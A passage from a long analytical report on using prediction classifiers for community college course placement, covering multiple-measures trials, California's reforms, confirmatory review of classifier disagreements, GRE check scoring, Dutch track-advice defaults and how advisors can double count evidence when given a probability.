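At the same college, the researchers checked both systems for bias. They measured the gaps between groups among students who would pass and among students who would fail, then averaged them. On the mathematics test, Black students scored at least 0.37 standard deviations below white students with the same prospects, and women scored at least 0.30 below men. In the formula's predictions, the racial gap was about 0.05 and the gender gap was close to zero. The English test also put Black and Hispanic students at a disadvantage, but in that subject the formula slightly favored Hispanic students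 over white students.

### Twelve colleges and four kinds of student

*Increasing Gatekeeper Course Completion* (Cullinan and Biedzio, 2021) describes a trial at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin that used simple rules instead of a formula. Students who missed the test cut score had other ways to qualify for college-level courses. Depending on the college and subject, they could qualify with a high school GPA that met a cutoff between 2.3 and 3.0, or with a high score on a questionnaire about motivation or persistence. Nobody could lose a college-level placement under these rules. The colleges had rejected a weighted formula partly because of its cost and partly because the New York results showed harm to students whom a formula moved down.

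In a December 2024 study, Litschwartz and colleagues combined the two trials and followed all 29,999 students for nine semesters. They sorted the students into four groups by where each system would have placed them.

| Test score says | Multiple measures say | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| College-level | College-level | 43% | 19% |
| Remedial | College-level (moved up) | 28% | 15% |
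| College-level | Remedial (moved down) | 3% | 4% |
| Remedial | Remedial | 25% | 62% |

The two systems agreed on placement for 68% of students in English and 81% in mathematics. This was partly because faculty generally set the new thresholds high enough to avoid a dramatic rise in college-level placements.

Students whom multiple measures moved up to a college-level course were more likely to complete the first college-level course than similar students who stayed in the remedial course, by 7.6 percentage points in English and 8.1 points in mathematics. They also earned about two more college credits. More than half of those extra credits came from other subjects, possibly because colleges often require students to finish remedial English before taking courses such as sociology. They were about 1.5 points more likely to earn a credential or transfer to a four-year college, but a difference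 that small could be due to chance.

Students whom the New York formulas moved down in English were 7.0 percentage points less likely to complete the college-level course and 5.1 points less likely to earn a credential or transfer. Those moved down in mathematics were 3.4 points less likely to complete the course, but that difference could be due to chance.

Across all 29,999 students, multiple measures had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But when a college changes few placements, the average effect is likely to be small even if the affected students gain a lot. If 28% of English test takers gain 7.6 points and 3% lose 7.0, the average gain is about 1.9 points among test takers and about 1.4 across the whole sample, a quarter of which took no English test. The measured effect was 0.9 with a standard error of 0.5, which is compatible with a gain of 1.4.

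Litschwartz and colleagues conclude from these results that wider access mattered more than better prediction. The same formula moved some students up and others down. If it had helped by matching students to the right course, both groups should have gained, but only the students who moved up to the college-level course did.

### Likely to pass and better off

The formula can predict passing well and still place students badly, because the chance of passing is only half of what a college needs to know. The benefit of starting a student in the college-level course is

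benefit = P(completes it if she starts there) − P(completes it if she starts in the remedial course).

A placement classifier roughly estimates a student's chance of completing college mathematics if she starts there, but not her chance if she starts in the remedial course. Suppose Ruth's chances are 64% if she starts in college mathematics and 50% if she starts in the remedial course, while Omar's are 85% and 83%. Omar is more likely to pass, but a remedial placement would lower Ruth's chance by 14 percentage points and his by only 2. A third student, with chances of 35% and 20%, will probably fail the college-level course but is still better off starting in it, at least if completing it is all that matters.

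Bergman and colleagues note that colleges don't seem to place students according to how much each course would help them, and suggest that future algorithms might predict each course's effect instead of the chance of passing.

The two quantities diverge in the synthesis's New York results. The table gives the share of students who completed the college-level course within nine semesters.

| Students whom only one system favored | Started college-level | Started remedial | Benefit |
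|---|---|---|---|
| English, formula | 43.9% | 38.9% | +5.0 points |
| English, test | 37.2% | 30.2% | +7.0 points |
| Mathematics, formula | 36.3% | 31.0% | +5.3 points |
| Mathematics, test | 30.3% | 26.9% | +3.4 points |

In the first column, the formula does better in both subjects because the students it favored completed the course more often than those the test favored. In the last column, it has no clear advantage. The students it favored would also have done better than the others if they had started in remedial courses, so the gain from placing them higher was no larger in English and only slightly larger in mathematics.

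These numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect of better prediction when access to college-level courses stays the same. If a college used the formula to move one student up for each one it moved down, the number of college-level placements would not change. In English, 100 such swaps would produce about 2 fewer completions, with a 95% range from 9 fewer to 5 more. In mathematics, they would produce about 2 more, with a range from 5 fewer to 9 more. Kopko and colleagues, who processed the New York data differently, found somewhat larger gains for students moved up, but their figures lead to much the same answer. Better prediction on its own therefore had no detectable effect on completion, though the trial was too small to rule out a useful one.

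### What a defender of prediction could answer

Someone who still thinks accuracy matters has several replies, and some of them are good.

One explanation is that the formula had the wrong target and too high a threshold. On this view, the students it moved down did worse because faculty had decided that, for example, a 55% chance of passing was too low. With a lower cut point, the same formula would have left many of them in the college-level course. Harm from a strict threshold is therefore poor evidence against the formula's ranking of students, which determines who gets in rather than how many. This seems right to me, but the swap calculation already separates the effects of the threshold and the ranking, and it shows little benefit from the ranking.

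The measure of completion within nine semesters doesn't distinguish a student who passes at once from one who fails twice and then passes. Where the two systems disagreed, the students whom the formula chose passed more of their first-term credits. Using the better predictor therefore prevents some failures even when it doesn't raise the number of students who eventually complete the course, which matters if a college has a fixed number of seats or cares about failing grades for their own sake.

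Prediction may have made the wider access possible, but it is a less convincing explanation of why students gained, especially in English. Faculty agreed to admit more students after seeing projections that pass rates would hold, and the rates did hold. Such projections may well be how a college persuades a mathematics department. But the English formulas came from the kind of records that produced worse-than-useless predictions at one college, and English still had the larger gains in the full New York sample because its cut points let in many more students.

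The best reply is about the students whom neither trial tested. Everyone in the two disagreement groups had either a good enough test score or good enough grades. Students with neither started in remedial courses whichever system placed them, and they made up 62% of the mathematics sample. Litschwartz and colleagues say their data can't show whether these students would gain from starting higher. Some of them may benefit from a remedial course, and identifying them would take some kind of prediction.

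Litschwartz and colleagues report that students with weaker grades gained the most from being moved up in English, but two columns in their table are probably swapped. The table shows a gain of 13.9 points for students with a high school GPA below 3.0 and 5.5 points for those above 3.0. It also shows that 44% of the lower-GPA students in the comparison group completed college English, against 30% of the higher-GPA students, and that the lower-GPA students earned far more credits. If the columns are swapped, the students with weaker grades gained 5.5 points, which could be chance, and the stronger students gained 13.9. There would still be no sign that moving up harmed the weaker students.

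The case for wider access to college-level courses is strong for students with one good measure and one poor one, and somewhat stronger in English than in mathematics. It is unsettled for students with two poor measures. A low predicted chance of passing is therefore weak grounds for a reviewer to move a student down when her test score qualifies her for the college-level course.

### Starting nearly everyone in the college-level course

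Some states have gone well beyond the trials, especially California, which has the country's largest community college system. Research for Action (2026), a research organization evaluating California's reforms, lists related changes in Tennessee, Texas and Louisiana, which expanded corequisites.

Its first law, AB 705, passed in 2017. *Has Universal Access to Transfer-Level Courses Changed Student Outcomes* (Cuellar Mejia, 2026) summarizes the law as requiring colleges to maximize the likelihood that students start and complete transfer-level English and mathematics (courses that count toward a degree at a four-year university) within a year, and to rely mainly on high school courses and grades for placement. A second law, AB 1705, followed in 2022 and set new standards for students heading for calculus.

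In fall 2017, 30% of students taking mathematics for the first time at California's community colleges could start in a transfer-level course. By fall 2023 practically all could, and fewer than 300 students across the system enrolled below that level, according to *Remarkable Progress in Student Success Spurred by Reforms at California's Community Colleges*, testimony from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). The share of students completing transfer-level mathematics within a year rose from 26% in 2015–16 to 62% in 2023–24, according to *The Impact of AB 705/AB 1705 for California Community Colleges Statewide*. An earlier PPIC report attributes most of the initial gains to wider direct access.

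These comparisons over time had no randomly chosen group that kept the old rules, and other things also changed. But California's students include those whom both systems in the trials would have sent to remedial courses. A rise of 36 points would be hard to explain if starting in a higher course had seriously harmed most of them.

More recent gains must have come from something other than access, which had little room left to grow. Cuellar Mejia, Wigul and Severance (2026) report in a March policy brief that 58% of first-time mathematics students completed a transfer-level course on their first attempt in fall 2024, up 7 percentage points in two years. Most of the improvement came from statistics and liberal arts mathematics, which about six in ten of these students took. Courses leading to calculus, such as college algebra and precalculus, showed no similar gain. A student's choice of mathematics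 course now matters more than the old division between remedial and college-level courses, and a single probability of "passing college mathematics" would hide that choice.

Longer-term results also improved. Among students who started between 2019 and 2022, 11% transferred to a four-year college within two years, 4.5 percentage points more than among those who started between 2015 and 2018. Cuellar Mejia and colleagues also checked whether instructors had made their courses less demanding because students were less prepared. They found that students who passed on the first try later did about as well as successful students had before the reform.

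The main worry is the 42% of students who did not complete a course on their first attempt. They were more likely to leave without a degree, and only 4% transferred within two years, compared with 19% of those who completed the course the first time. Failing may have discouraged some of them, or the same difficulties may have caused them both to fail and to leave. The old system did not serve students like these well either. Of those who started below transfer level, 3% transferred within two years, compared with 8% of later students who started in a transfer-level course with support.

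California has been more cautious about calculus. AB 1705 originally required colleges to start science and engineering students directly in calculus from July 2025. Research for Action reports that a December 2024 memo let colleges keep up to two semesters of preparatory courses, but they will have to show in a July 2027 review that these courses improve completion.

The evidence so far favors starting in calculus. In November 2025, the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office (2025) presented a study that grouped students by high school GPA and by whether they had passed trigonometry, precalculus or calculus in high school. Students who enrolled directly in calculus had the highest completion rates. The office cautions that the study was not a randomized trial, that statewide data cover only what colleges report, and that colleges often don't document how students challenged their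 placements. A student with a weak transcript who started in calculus may have persuaded the college to let her in because she had good reason to think she could pass. If so, her success would be weak evidence of how other students with the same transcript would do.

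## Confirmatory design: keeping the cut score and reviewing disagreements

In the confirmatory design, a college that isn't ready to give up its cut score uses a classifier to look for students the cut score has misplaced. How much this helps depends on how often the two systems make the same mistake and how reviewers handle the disagreements.

### From a score of 52 to a recorded decision

Ruth's score of 52 puts her in remedial mathematics. The classifier then works out its own placement, the college-level course at 64%, without showing it to anyone. Because the two placements differ, the software adds Ruth to a review list. Meanwhile, the college either holds back her notice or tells her that the placement is provisional. A reviewer, perhaps an advisor or a mathematics instructor, reads her file, may phone her, and either keeps the remedial placement or overrides it. The college then records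 the decision and the reason for it.

A review form is fairer if it requires a reason for every decision, not only for overrides. If only overrides need a reason, a busy reviewer can keep the cut-score placement with one click but must write a paragraph to change it, which slightly favors the cut score every time. The form should also store both placements, the probability and the classifier version, because a college that retrains its model each summer will otherwise be unable to tell which model raised which flag.

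This design assumes that the classifier was trained on course grades. If it was trained to reproduce the cut score's placements, the disagreements flagged for review would only be the classifier's errors in copying the cut score.

The simplest rule flags every disagreement between the cut score and the classifier. A stricter rule flags a disagreement only when the classifier's confidence is above some level, say 70%, so Ruth, at 64%, would stay in the remedial course with no review. The stricter rule gives a shorter list and, if the probabilities are well calibrated, one on which the classifier is right more often. But it also drops the cases where an advisor can probably add the most. At 64%, a phone call about Ruth's working hours could reasonably settle the decision, while at 90% the advisor will mostly agree with the classifier. The stricter rule therefore makes most sense where advisors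 have very little time.

A college can also review only the cases that could move a student up. The harm to students whom the New York formulas moved down in English is a good reason to do so. But under upward-only review, a student who scores 56 with a predicted chance of 25% goes into the college-level course without anyone looking at her file. The college can still offer her tutoring without changing her placement.

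### Hiding the classifier's answer

In an open review, the reviewer sees both placements and the probability. This information is useful, but a reviewer who sees a probability of 64% may simply go along with it. In a blind review, she reads Ruth's transcript and test results and decides on a placement before seeing the classifier's result. If she also favors the college-level course, that result has not influenced her decision.

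Blinding reviewers to the classifier's recommendation is difficult. When there are only two courses, a reviewer can infer it from the fact that a student was flagged. If Ruth has a remedial placement and is on the list, the classifier must favor the college-level course. Hiding her placement doesn't help much, because the reviewer knows that her score of 52 is below the cut score of 55. The college could mix in students whose placements agree. Adding one such student for every flagged student would hide the recommendation properly but double the number of reviews. Adding one for every four would increase reviews by only a quarter, but a reviewer who always assumed a disagreement would be right 80% of the time.

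An easier compromise is to have the reviewer enter a provisional decision, then see the probability, then confirm or revise. She knows the direction of the disagreement when she makes the provisional decision, but not its size. The two entries show how often she changed her decision after seeing the probability. No placement trial has compared blind and open review, so only reasoning supports this compromise.

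### What review can fix

Suppose that a placement counts as correct if it puts students who would pass the college-level course into it and puts everyone else in the remedial course. (This ignores how much each student gains from starting higher, but it keeps the arithmetic clear.) Then

errors removed = (wrong placements flagged × share that reviewers correct) − (correct placements flagged × share that reviewers wrongly change).

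The table below uses made-up error rates for 1,000 students in mathematics. The cut score misplaces 300 of them and the classifier would misplace 250.

| | Classifier correct | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut score correct | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Cut score wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The two systems disagree about 190 students, and only those students go to a reviewer. The cut score is wrong in 120 of these cases and the classifier in the other 70. If reviewers correct 70% of the 120 and wrongly change 20% of the 70, they remove 84 errors and add 14, reducing the total from 300 to 230. Always adopting the classifier's placement would leave 250 errors, so the reviewers' judgment prevents 20 more errors in this example. Reviewers who decided every case correctly would leave 180 errors.

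Those 180 are the students whom both systems misplace, and no amount of care by reviewers will reach them. A college can estimate their number if it has estimates of both error rates. With two courses, every flagged case is an error by exactly one of the systems, while every shared error counts once for each system, so

shared errors = (cut score's errors + classifier's errors − flags) / 2.

The two systems share (300 + 250 − 190) / 2 = 180 errors. If they made their mistakes independently, they would share only 75 errors and disagree about 400 students. A short review list can therefore mean that the systems share many errors. Of two equally accurate classifiers, the one that disagrees with the cut score more often is the better check on it, because it shares fewer of the cut score's mistakes.

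The cut score and the prediction formula can make the same error because both use the student's test score. A student with a fever might score 30 points lower on the algebra test than she would have in good health, and the cut score would then place her in the remedial course. In the typical New York mathematics formula, each test point adds 0.4 percentage points to the predicted chance of passing, so the fever would also lower her prediction by 12 percentage points, perhaps from 66% to 54%. That is below the 60% threshold, so the formula would place her in the remedial course too, and nobody would review her placement because the two results match.

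A college could avoid this by building the checking classifier without test scores. Going by the New York formulas, leaving them out would reduce accuracy only slightly in English but might reduce it noticeably in mathematics.

The model and the cut score can agree on a placement that is wrong. In the example, they agree about 810 students, and 180 of those placements, or 22%, are wrong. A mathematics department told that "the new model agrees with our cut score 81% of the time" may well take this as evidence that the cut score works well. A college should at least avoid marking the unflagged placements as "confirmed" in students' records.

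### How many hours it takes

Across the two multiple measures trials, the disagreement rates were 19% in mathematics and 32% in English. At those rates, if 1,000 students take both tests and each review lasts 20 minutes, a college needs about 63 hours for the 190 mathematics cases and 107 hours for the 320 English cases. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and a review that includes a phone call could easily take longer. One advisor spending 30 hours a week on reviews would need nearly six weeks, but many students take the test only days before they register.

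In the made-up mathematics example, 63 hours of work removed 70 errors, or a little under an hour per student. That seems like little time compared with a term in the wrong course.

Upward-only review would still take about 50 hours in mathematics and 93 in English, since 15% and 28% of students in the combined trials would have moved up. The main reason to adopt it is to avoid harmful downward moves rather than to save time. The classifier's threshold affects the workload much more, so faculty who set it also determine how many files need review. The New York formulas on their own changed 55% of English placements because faculty had set generous cut points, and reviewing that many cases would take 183 hours.

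### A machine score that only calls in another reader

The closest long-running parallel is essay scoring on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Before 2008, two trained people scored each essay on a six-point scale. That year, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, began using a program called e-rater, which scores essays from features such as grammar, organization and vocabulary.

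In what ETS calls check scoring, ETS uses the machine score from e-rater only to decide whether a second person reads the essay. One person and e-rater each score the essay. If the scores are within half a point of each other, the person's score stands. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores.

Two human readers could differ by a full point before ETS brought in a third. ETS set a stricter limit of half a point for e-rater because it scored some groups differently from human readers. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes an evaluation of more than 750,000 essays. On one of the test's two essay types, e-rater scored test takers in China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did. On the other, it scored African American test takers as much as 0.18 standard deviations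 lower. With the half-point limit, enough of these essays went to a second person that no group's final scores differed by a worrying amount.

With the strict limit, ETS expected 41% of essays of one type and 47% of the other to need more than one human reader, even with e-rater. More than 655,000 people took the test in 2012, according to Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, and each wrote two essays. At those rates, ETS would have needed about 576,000 second readings that year instead of 1.3 million. This is a large reduction, but a well-funded testing company still accepted flags on nearly half its cases, far more than the handful a college might hope for.

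To see what the extra readings achieved, the ETS researcher Brent Bridgeman studied 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice. He used the score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, as the standard and measured how closely various ways of scoring the other sitting matched it.

| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
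| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person averaged with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Based on the half-point column, check scoring gave about 70% of the improvement that having a second person read every essay would have given. Averaging the machine and human scores did even better, without a second reader.

Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) later argued in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* for replacing check scoring with this kind of average, known as contributory scoring. ETS seems to have made the change. Two test-preparation companies, Inspira Advantage (2026) and PrepScholar (*How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*), say that ETS averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree and uses two human raters when they don't. Neither company speaks for ETS, so the details may be wrong.

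Averaging human and machine scores lets the machine's errors affect the result. In a smaller sample of essays from mainland China, e-rater's average score was 3.74 and the human average was 3.29, possibly because some students had memorized long passages of correct but generic English. Averaging the two without a limit on the gap would have raised these students' scores by about 0.2 points. ETS had to weigh that against better accuracy for most people, and a college that moves from flags to a combined formula faces much the same choice.

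Check scoring, like the confirmatory design, misses errors when the two results it compares are wrong in the same way. Developers train programs like e-rater on essays that people have scored, and Zhang points out that the programs can inherit those people's biases. If a reader marks an essay down because of a stereotype and e-rater has learned the same bias, the scores match and no second person reads the essay.

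The comparison with placement is limited because everything a GRE reader needs is on the page, while Ruth's reviewer has to predict a grade she hasn't earned yet. There is no reason to expect placement reviewers to achieve 70% of any ideal improvement. ETS also hires and monitors people specifically to score essays, whereas a college would probably give the reviews to advisors who are already busy.

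### Dutch schools and the power of the default

Dutch schools provide evidence on a different problem, how people respond when a second measure suggests that their own judgment was wrong. The evidence comes from the move from primary to secondary school, at about age 12, so it concerns children and school tracks rather than college courses, and it does not involve a classifier. But the data are national, and the procedure is very similar to upward-only review.

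In the last year of primary school, each pupil gets provisional advice from the school about which track to enter. The tracks run from prevocational education (vmbo) through general secondary education (havo) to pre-university education (vwo). The pupil then takes a national test. The school must reconsider its advice if the result points to a higher track, but the advice stands if the result points to a lower one.

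Until the 2022–23 school year, a school in this position had to reconsider its advice but could leave it unchanged. Since 2023–24 it has had to raise the advice unless that would be against the pupil's interest, in which case it must explain why. Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck (2026), in *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025*, report that schools raised the advice in fewer than 30% of these cases under the old rule, 76% in the first year of the new rule, and 71% in the second.

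A change in which decision schools had to justify seems the most likely reason that the rate more than doubled at once. The schools and the kind of evidence they had were the same, and schools usually kept their advice when they could do so without giving a reason. But a comparison over time can't rule out other causes, and the test itself changed in the same year.

That result is discouraging for the confirmatory design. As usually described, the design works like the old Dutch rule, because the cut score's placement stands unless a reviewer acts. A placement reviewer has less to defend than a Dutch school, since she is checking a cut score rather than her own opinion of a child. But she may defend the cut score just as firmly if she helped choose it or teaches the course that overplaced students fail.

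The reviewer's experience will also mislead her, because she will hear about students she overplaces but not those she leaves underplaced. After a few years, even a conscientious reviewer could come to believe that flags are usually wrong.

Suppose reviewers in the mathematics example change flagged placements at the Dutch rates but can't tell good flags from bad ones. If they change 30%, they correct 36 of the 120 wrong placements and spoil 21 of the 70 correct ones, so 63 hours of work removes 15 errors. If they change 71%, they remove about 36 errors. Adopting the classifier's placement every time would remove 50 errors without any review. Review is worth the time only when reviewers can recognize which flags are right, and a high rate of change doesn't show that they can.

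### Which pupils schools moved up

In 2024–25, 28% of Dutch pupils scored above their provisional advice. Vreeken and colleagues break the figures down by socioeconomic status, which they measure by a pupil's estimated risk of underachieving because of home circumstances. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Socioeconomic status | Scored above the advice | Of these, school raised the advice | Share of all pupils with raised advice |
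|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38% | 75% | about 28% |
| Average | 28% | 69% | about 19% |
| High | 14% | 80% | about 11% |

(The monitor's summary gives 21% and 18% for the other two groups beside the 28%, but these numbers seem to belong to its breakdown by family origin.)

Low-status pupils gained most often because the test contradicted their advice much more often. When the test did contradict the advice, though, schools were more willing to raise it for high-status pupils. A review step can therefore help a disadvantaged group overall while treating its members less generously in individual cases. A college that looks only at who moved up would miss this less generous treatment.

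Much of the difference in the first column comes from pupils' initial advice. Among pupils with advice for the combined havo/vwo level, 14% of both the low-status and high-status groups scored higher. Low-status pupils more often start with advice for the vocational tracks, where scoring higher is common in every group.

Part of that disagreement comes from how the categories are defined. The test result nearly always names two neighboring tracks, but a school's advice may name only one, in which case the two can't match exactly. Among pupils advised to enter the most practical vmbo track, 93% scored "above" their advice. A college that compares a three-level rule with a two-level classifier, or treats a corequisite as a separate level in only one of them, could fill its review list with disagreements of this kind.

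Schools raised their advice more often when the disagreement was larger. Pupils whose advice already named two tracks had to score a double category higher to qualify for reconsideration, and schools raised the advice at least 88% of the time for several of these groups. This supports showing reviewers the size of each disagreement, or reviewing the largest ones first.

Schools in the most urban areas also raised the advice more often, in 83% of eligible cases compared with 63% in the least urban areas. The national report *Staat van het onderwijs 2026* (2026) describes the same divide between the Randstad, the urban west of the country, and the north and east. The new default narrowed such differences but did not remove them. Half of schools now raise the advice in all or a large majority of cases, but 18% still do so rarely or never. Pupils with the same advice and the same result can therefore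 get different decisions at different schools, as could students at one college with different advisors.

Accusing anyone on this basis requires care. In the first two years of the new rule, 240 school sites raised no advice. At 41% of them no pupil had qualified, and at another 46% fewer than five had. Only 29 sites, about 0.5% of Dutch schools, had turned down five or more chances. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) says that the ministry is discussing with the school inspectorate whether to study the reasons. Similarly, an advisor who has overridden nothing may have seen only three flags.

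None of this shows that raising the advice was good for the pupils. The monitor's measure of advice is where pupils are in the third year of secondary school, a year that the first group under the new rule reached only in autumn 2026.

### When the classifier is wrong

The main merit of the confirmatory design is that a faulty classifier can't change a student's placement by itself. Suppose a transcript import fails and every student's GPA arrives as zero. If the classifier placed students directly, it could send hundreds of them to remedial courses before anyone noticed. Under confirmatory review, the same fault produces a long list of odd downward flags, and the students stay where the cut score put them. With upward-only review, the list is almost empty, and the college is effectively using its cut score alone. That failure is harmless but easy to miss, so someone should monitor the length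 of the list.

ETS has tested this protection. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased e-rater, as if its developers had trained it on a weaker group of test takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%. Final scores came closer to what human readers alone would have given, presumably because more essays had a second human reader. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) likewise concluded that check scoring had kept the unmodified e-rater's group differences from harming test takers.

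This worked for the GRE partly because an essay whose two scores disagree has no final score until another person reads it. Ruth, however, already has a placement when her two placements disagree, and if nobody reviews her file before registration, she starts in the remedial course. Ignoring a flag therefore has the same result as rejecting it, and advisors could stop reviewing altogether in a busy August while the placements still looked normal.

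Keeping the cut score protects students from a bad classifier, but it can also preserve the cut score's own errors. The existing rule underplaced students in the records, and each time a reviewer dismisses a flag or never opens it, another such student may stay in the wrong course.

A college could copy the new Dutch rule and let an upward flag take effect on a fixed date unless a reviewer gives a reason against it. Missed reviews would then favor the student. But the classifier would place students whenever nobody reviewed the flag, and the design would lose the advantage that made it attractive. The rule is therefore a poor choice for a new and untested classifier. It becomes a good one once the college has seen how a year's worth of students did after moving up and the predictions have held, because the trials found that students who moved up generally gained, and the remaining risk is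 mostly of letting in too many.

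## Hybrid design: giving the advisor a probability

Under the hybrid design, every student meets an advisor, so nobody can lose out because a flag went unopened. At 20 minutes each, meetings with 1,000 students take about 333 hours, compared with 63 hours for reviewing only the mathematics disagreements under the confirmatory design. Many colleges hold such meetings anyway. The meetings also let the college use whatever advisors learn by asking students questions. This helps only if advisors can combine what they learn with a percentage, which is harder than it may seem.

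### Ruth's twenty minutes

The advisor's screen shows that Ruth scored 52 against a cut score of 55, had a high school GPA of 3.3, graduated two years ago, and has a 64% chance of earning a C or better in college-level mathematics. If the classifier was trained on course grades and its probabilities are calibrated, the advisor can improve on the 64% only with information that wasn't in the classifier's inputs.

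Ruth mentions that she took the test with a fever. That makes one of the classifier's inputs wrong, so the best response is to correct it, perhaps by having her retake the test, and run the classifier again. In the typical New York formula, a score 20 points higher would raise her probability by 8 percentage points, to 72%. Similarly, if an old transcript shows that Ruth passed algebra at another college and the credit never reached her record, the advisor should add it and, if the classifier can use it, recalculate.

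Ruth's job is a harder case. She will be working 30 hours a week, which the classifier doesn't know. But the 64% is the success rate of past students with records like hers, and many of them had jobs too. If nearly all of them did, Ruth's job is no reason to change the number. Suppose instead that working 30 hours was 1.5 times as common among similar students who failed as among those who passed. Her odds of passing would then fall from 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1, to about 1.2 to 1, which is a 54% chance. Nobody knows the real ratio, because the college never recorded who worked, so an advisor has to guess it, probably from a few students she remembers.

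Ruth's plans may matter more than either. If she wants to be a nurse and her program requires statistics, the advisor needs a prediction for statistics rather than the 64% chance in college algebra.

Ruth and her advisor may then disagree about which course she should take. Given how students in the trials fared, a reasonable rule would let a student with one good measure take the college-level course if she wants to, even against advice. A college should also know how often its advisors depart from the number. An advisor who never does is only formally the decision-maker, which can matter legally as well as educationally.

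### Counting the test twice

The 64% already reflects Ruth's test score of 52. If the advisor lowers that estimate a little because of the score, she counts the same evidence twice.

Odds show how large this mistake can be. The rule for updating them is

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is how many times more common the evidence is among students who pass than among students who fail. Take a student whose other records make passing and failing equally likely, so that her odds are 1 to 1. Her test score is three times as common among students who pass. Her new odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, and a good classifier would output 75%. If her advisor sees the strong score beside the 75% and multiplies by three again, the odds become 9 to 1, and the advisor treats her as having a 90% chance.

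For Ruth, double counting makes the estimate too low. Suppose the rest of her record would give her a 78% chance of passing, and a score like hers is half as common among students who pass as among those who fail. Her score lowers the estimate to 64%. If an advisor counts the score again, the estimate falls to 47%, and with a threshold of 60% she is back in the remedial course. Double counting can therefore have the same effect as the old cut score on students with good grades and a poor test result, the students a college most hopes the classifier will find.

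Economists call this error "correlation neglect" because the person treats two related pieces of evidence as independent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows that trained professionals make it too, citing an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored how much the predictions relied on information they already had.

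Advisors may be open to the same mistake. In *AdVizor*, Weagant, Zhao and colleagues tested a prediction display with four experienced advisors at Ontario Tech University, who used it in ten mock meetings with students. Three of the four said it confirmed their own deductions and gave them more credibility. But the display's random forest used the student's past grades, which advisors also use, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. An advisor who becomes much more confident because of it has probably counted the grades twice.

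A college can make the error less likely by changing what the advisor sees on the screen. It could show the probability and hide the test score, which would lose little in English, where the New York formulas hardly depended on the test. It could also show two probabilities, "78% without the test, 64% with it", so that the advisor can see how much the score of 52 has already lowered the probability. The second option seems better for mathematics, because if the student was ill on the day of the test, the advisor can also see how much depends on the score. Neither option has been tested with placement advisors.

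### When an advisor and a classifier do better together

The same six researchers published two mathematical models of double counting in 2026. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person estimating a quantity. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person making a yes-or-no decision, which is closer to placement.

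Both models treat evidence as a pool of clues, some held by the person and some by the AI. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who allows for the overlap correctly never does worse with the AI than without it. Someone who ignores it gains from the new clues but counts the shared ones twice, so the AI helps only when the gain is larger than the loss from double counting.

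The second model also includes trust, which is how much weight the person gives the AI's evidence compared with what it deserves. The table applies this model's formulas to an advisor who would be right about 65% of students on her own and who ignores the overlap completely. The percentages in the last three columns are the classifier's accuracy on its own.

| Overlap | Weight on the classifier | Advisor alone is best | The two together are best | Classifier alone is best |
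|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Full | Never | Below 70% | Above 70% |
| 80% | Full | Below 62% | 62–66% | Above 66% |
| 40% | About a quarter | Never | Below 67% | Above 67% |
| 80% | About a quarter | Never | Below 66% | Above 66% |

With 80% overlap and full trust, a classifier that is right 60% of the time makes the advisor less accurate than she would be alone, even though it does better than chance. Distrust protects her from this, but it also means she benefits less from a good classifier. At 40% overlap, distrust lowers the accuracy at which the classifier alone outperforms the pair from 70% to 67%. Training advisors to trust the probability more would therefore be a mistake at a college with a weak classifier.

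When the person gives full weight to the AI, both models have a turning point at 50% overlap, below which even a weak AI helps. The version by Amin and colleagues also has a higher level of overlap above which the pair is never best, whatever the AI's ability. Both models imply that if an AI keeps improving while people keep making the same error, the AI will eventually do better alone. That result depends on the error, because a person who weighs correctly always adds something unless the AI already has all of her evidence.

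Kong and colleagues also fitted their model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part they used, workers first answered alone and then saw the response of one of two language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both now well behind current systems. Seeing the response raised workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%. Workers with GPT-4o, the stronger model, reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. Workers with Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone.

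The workers' main problem was distrust of the AI, whose evidence they gave roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved. They did not ignore overlap completely, but the data could not show how far they allowed for it. The estimated overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and about 20% in mathematics.

Placement probably involves far more overlap. A New York formula used about four facts, and an advisor with Ruth's record open can see all of them. If we count only the facts each has, the overlap is 100%, and the advisor and classifier together cannot beat the better of the two. But in the models, whoever has a clue also knows how well it predicts the outcome. An advisor can see a GPA of 3.3 without knowing how past students with a 3.3 did in the course, and the classifier supplies that information. The effective overlap must therefore be lower, but nobody has measured it for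 placement.

### What Georgia State's advisors knew

An advisor can also add information of her own. The best evidence on this comes from Georgia State University, one of eleven institutions in a trial of intensive advising that began in 2016. The trial there assigned 520 new students to specially trained advisors and 517 to the usual ones. The trained advisors regularly reviewed degree plans and contacted students early when problems appeared. They could also see each student's predicted academic risk in commercial software.

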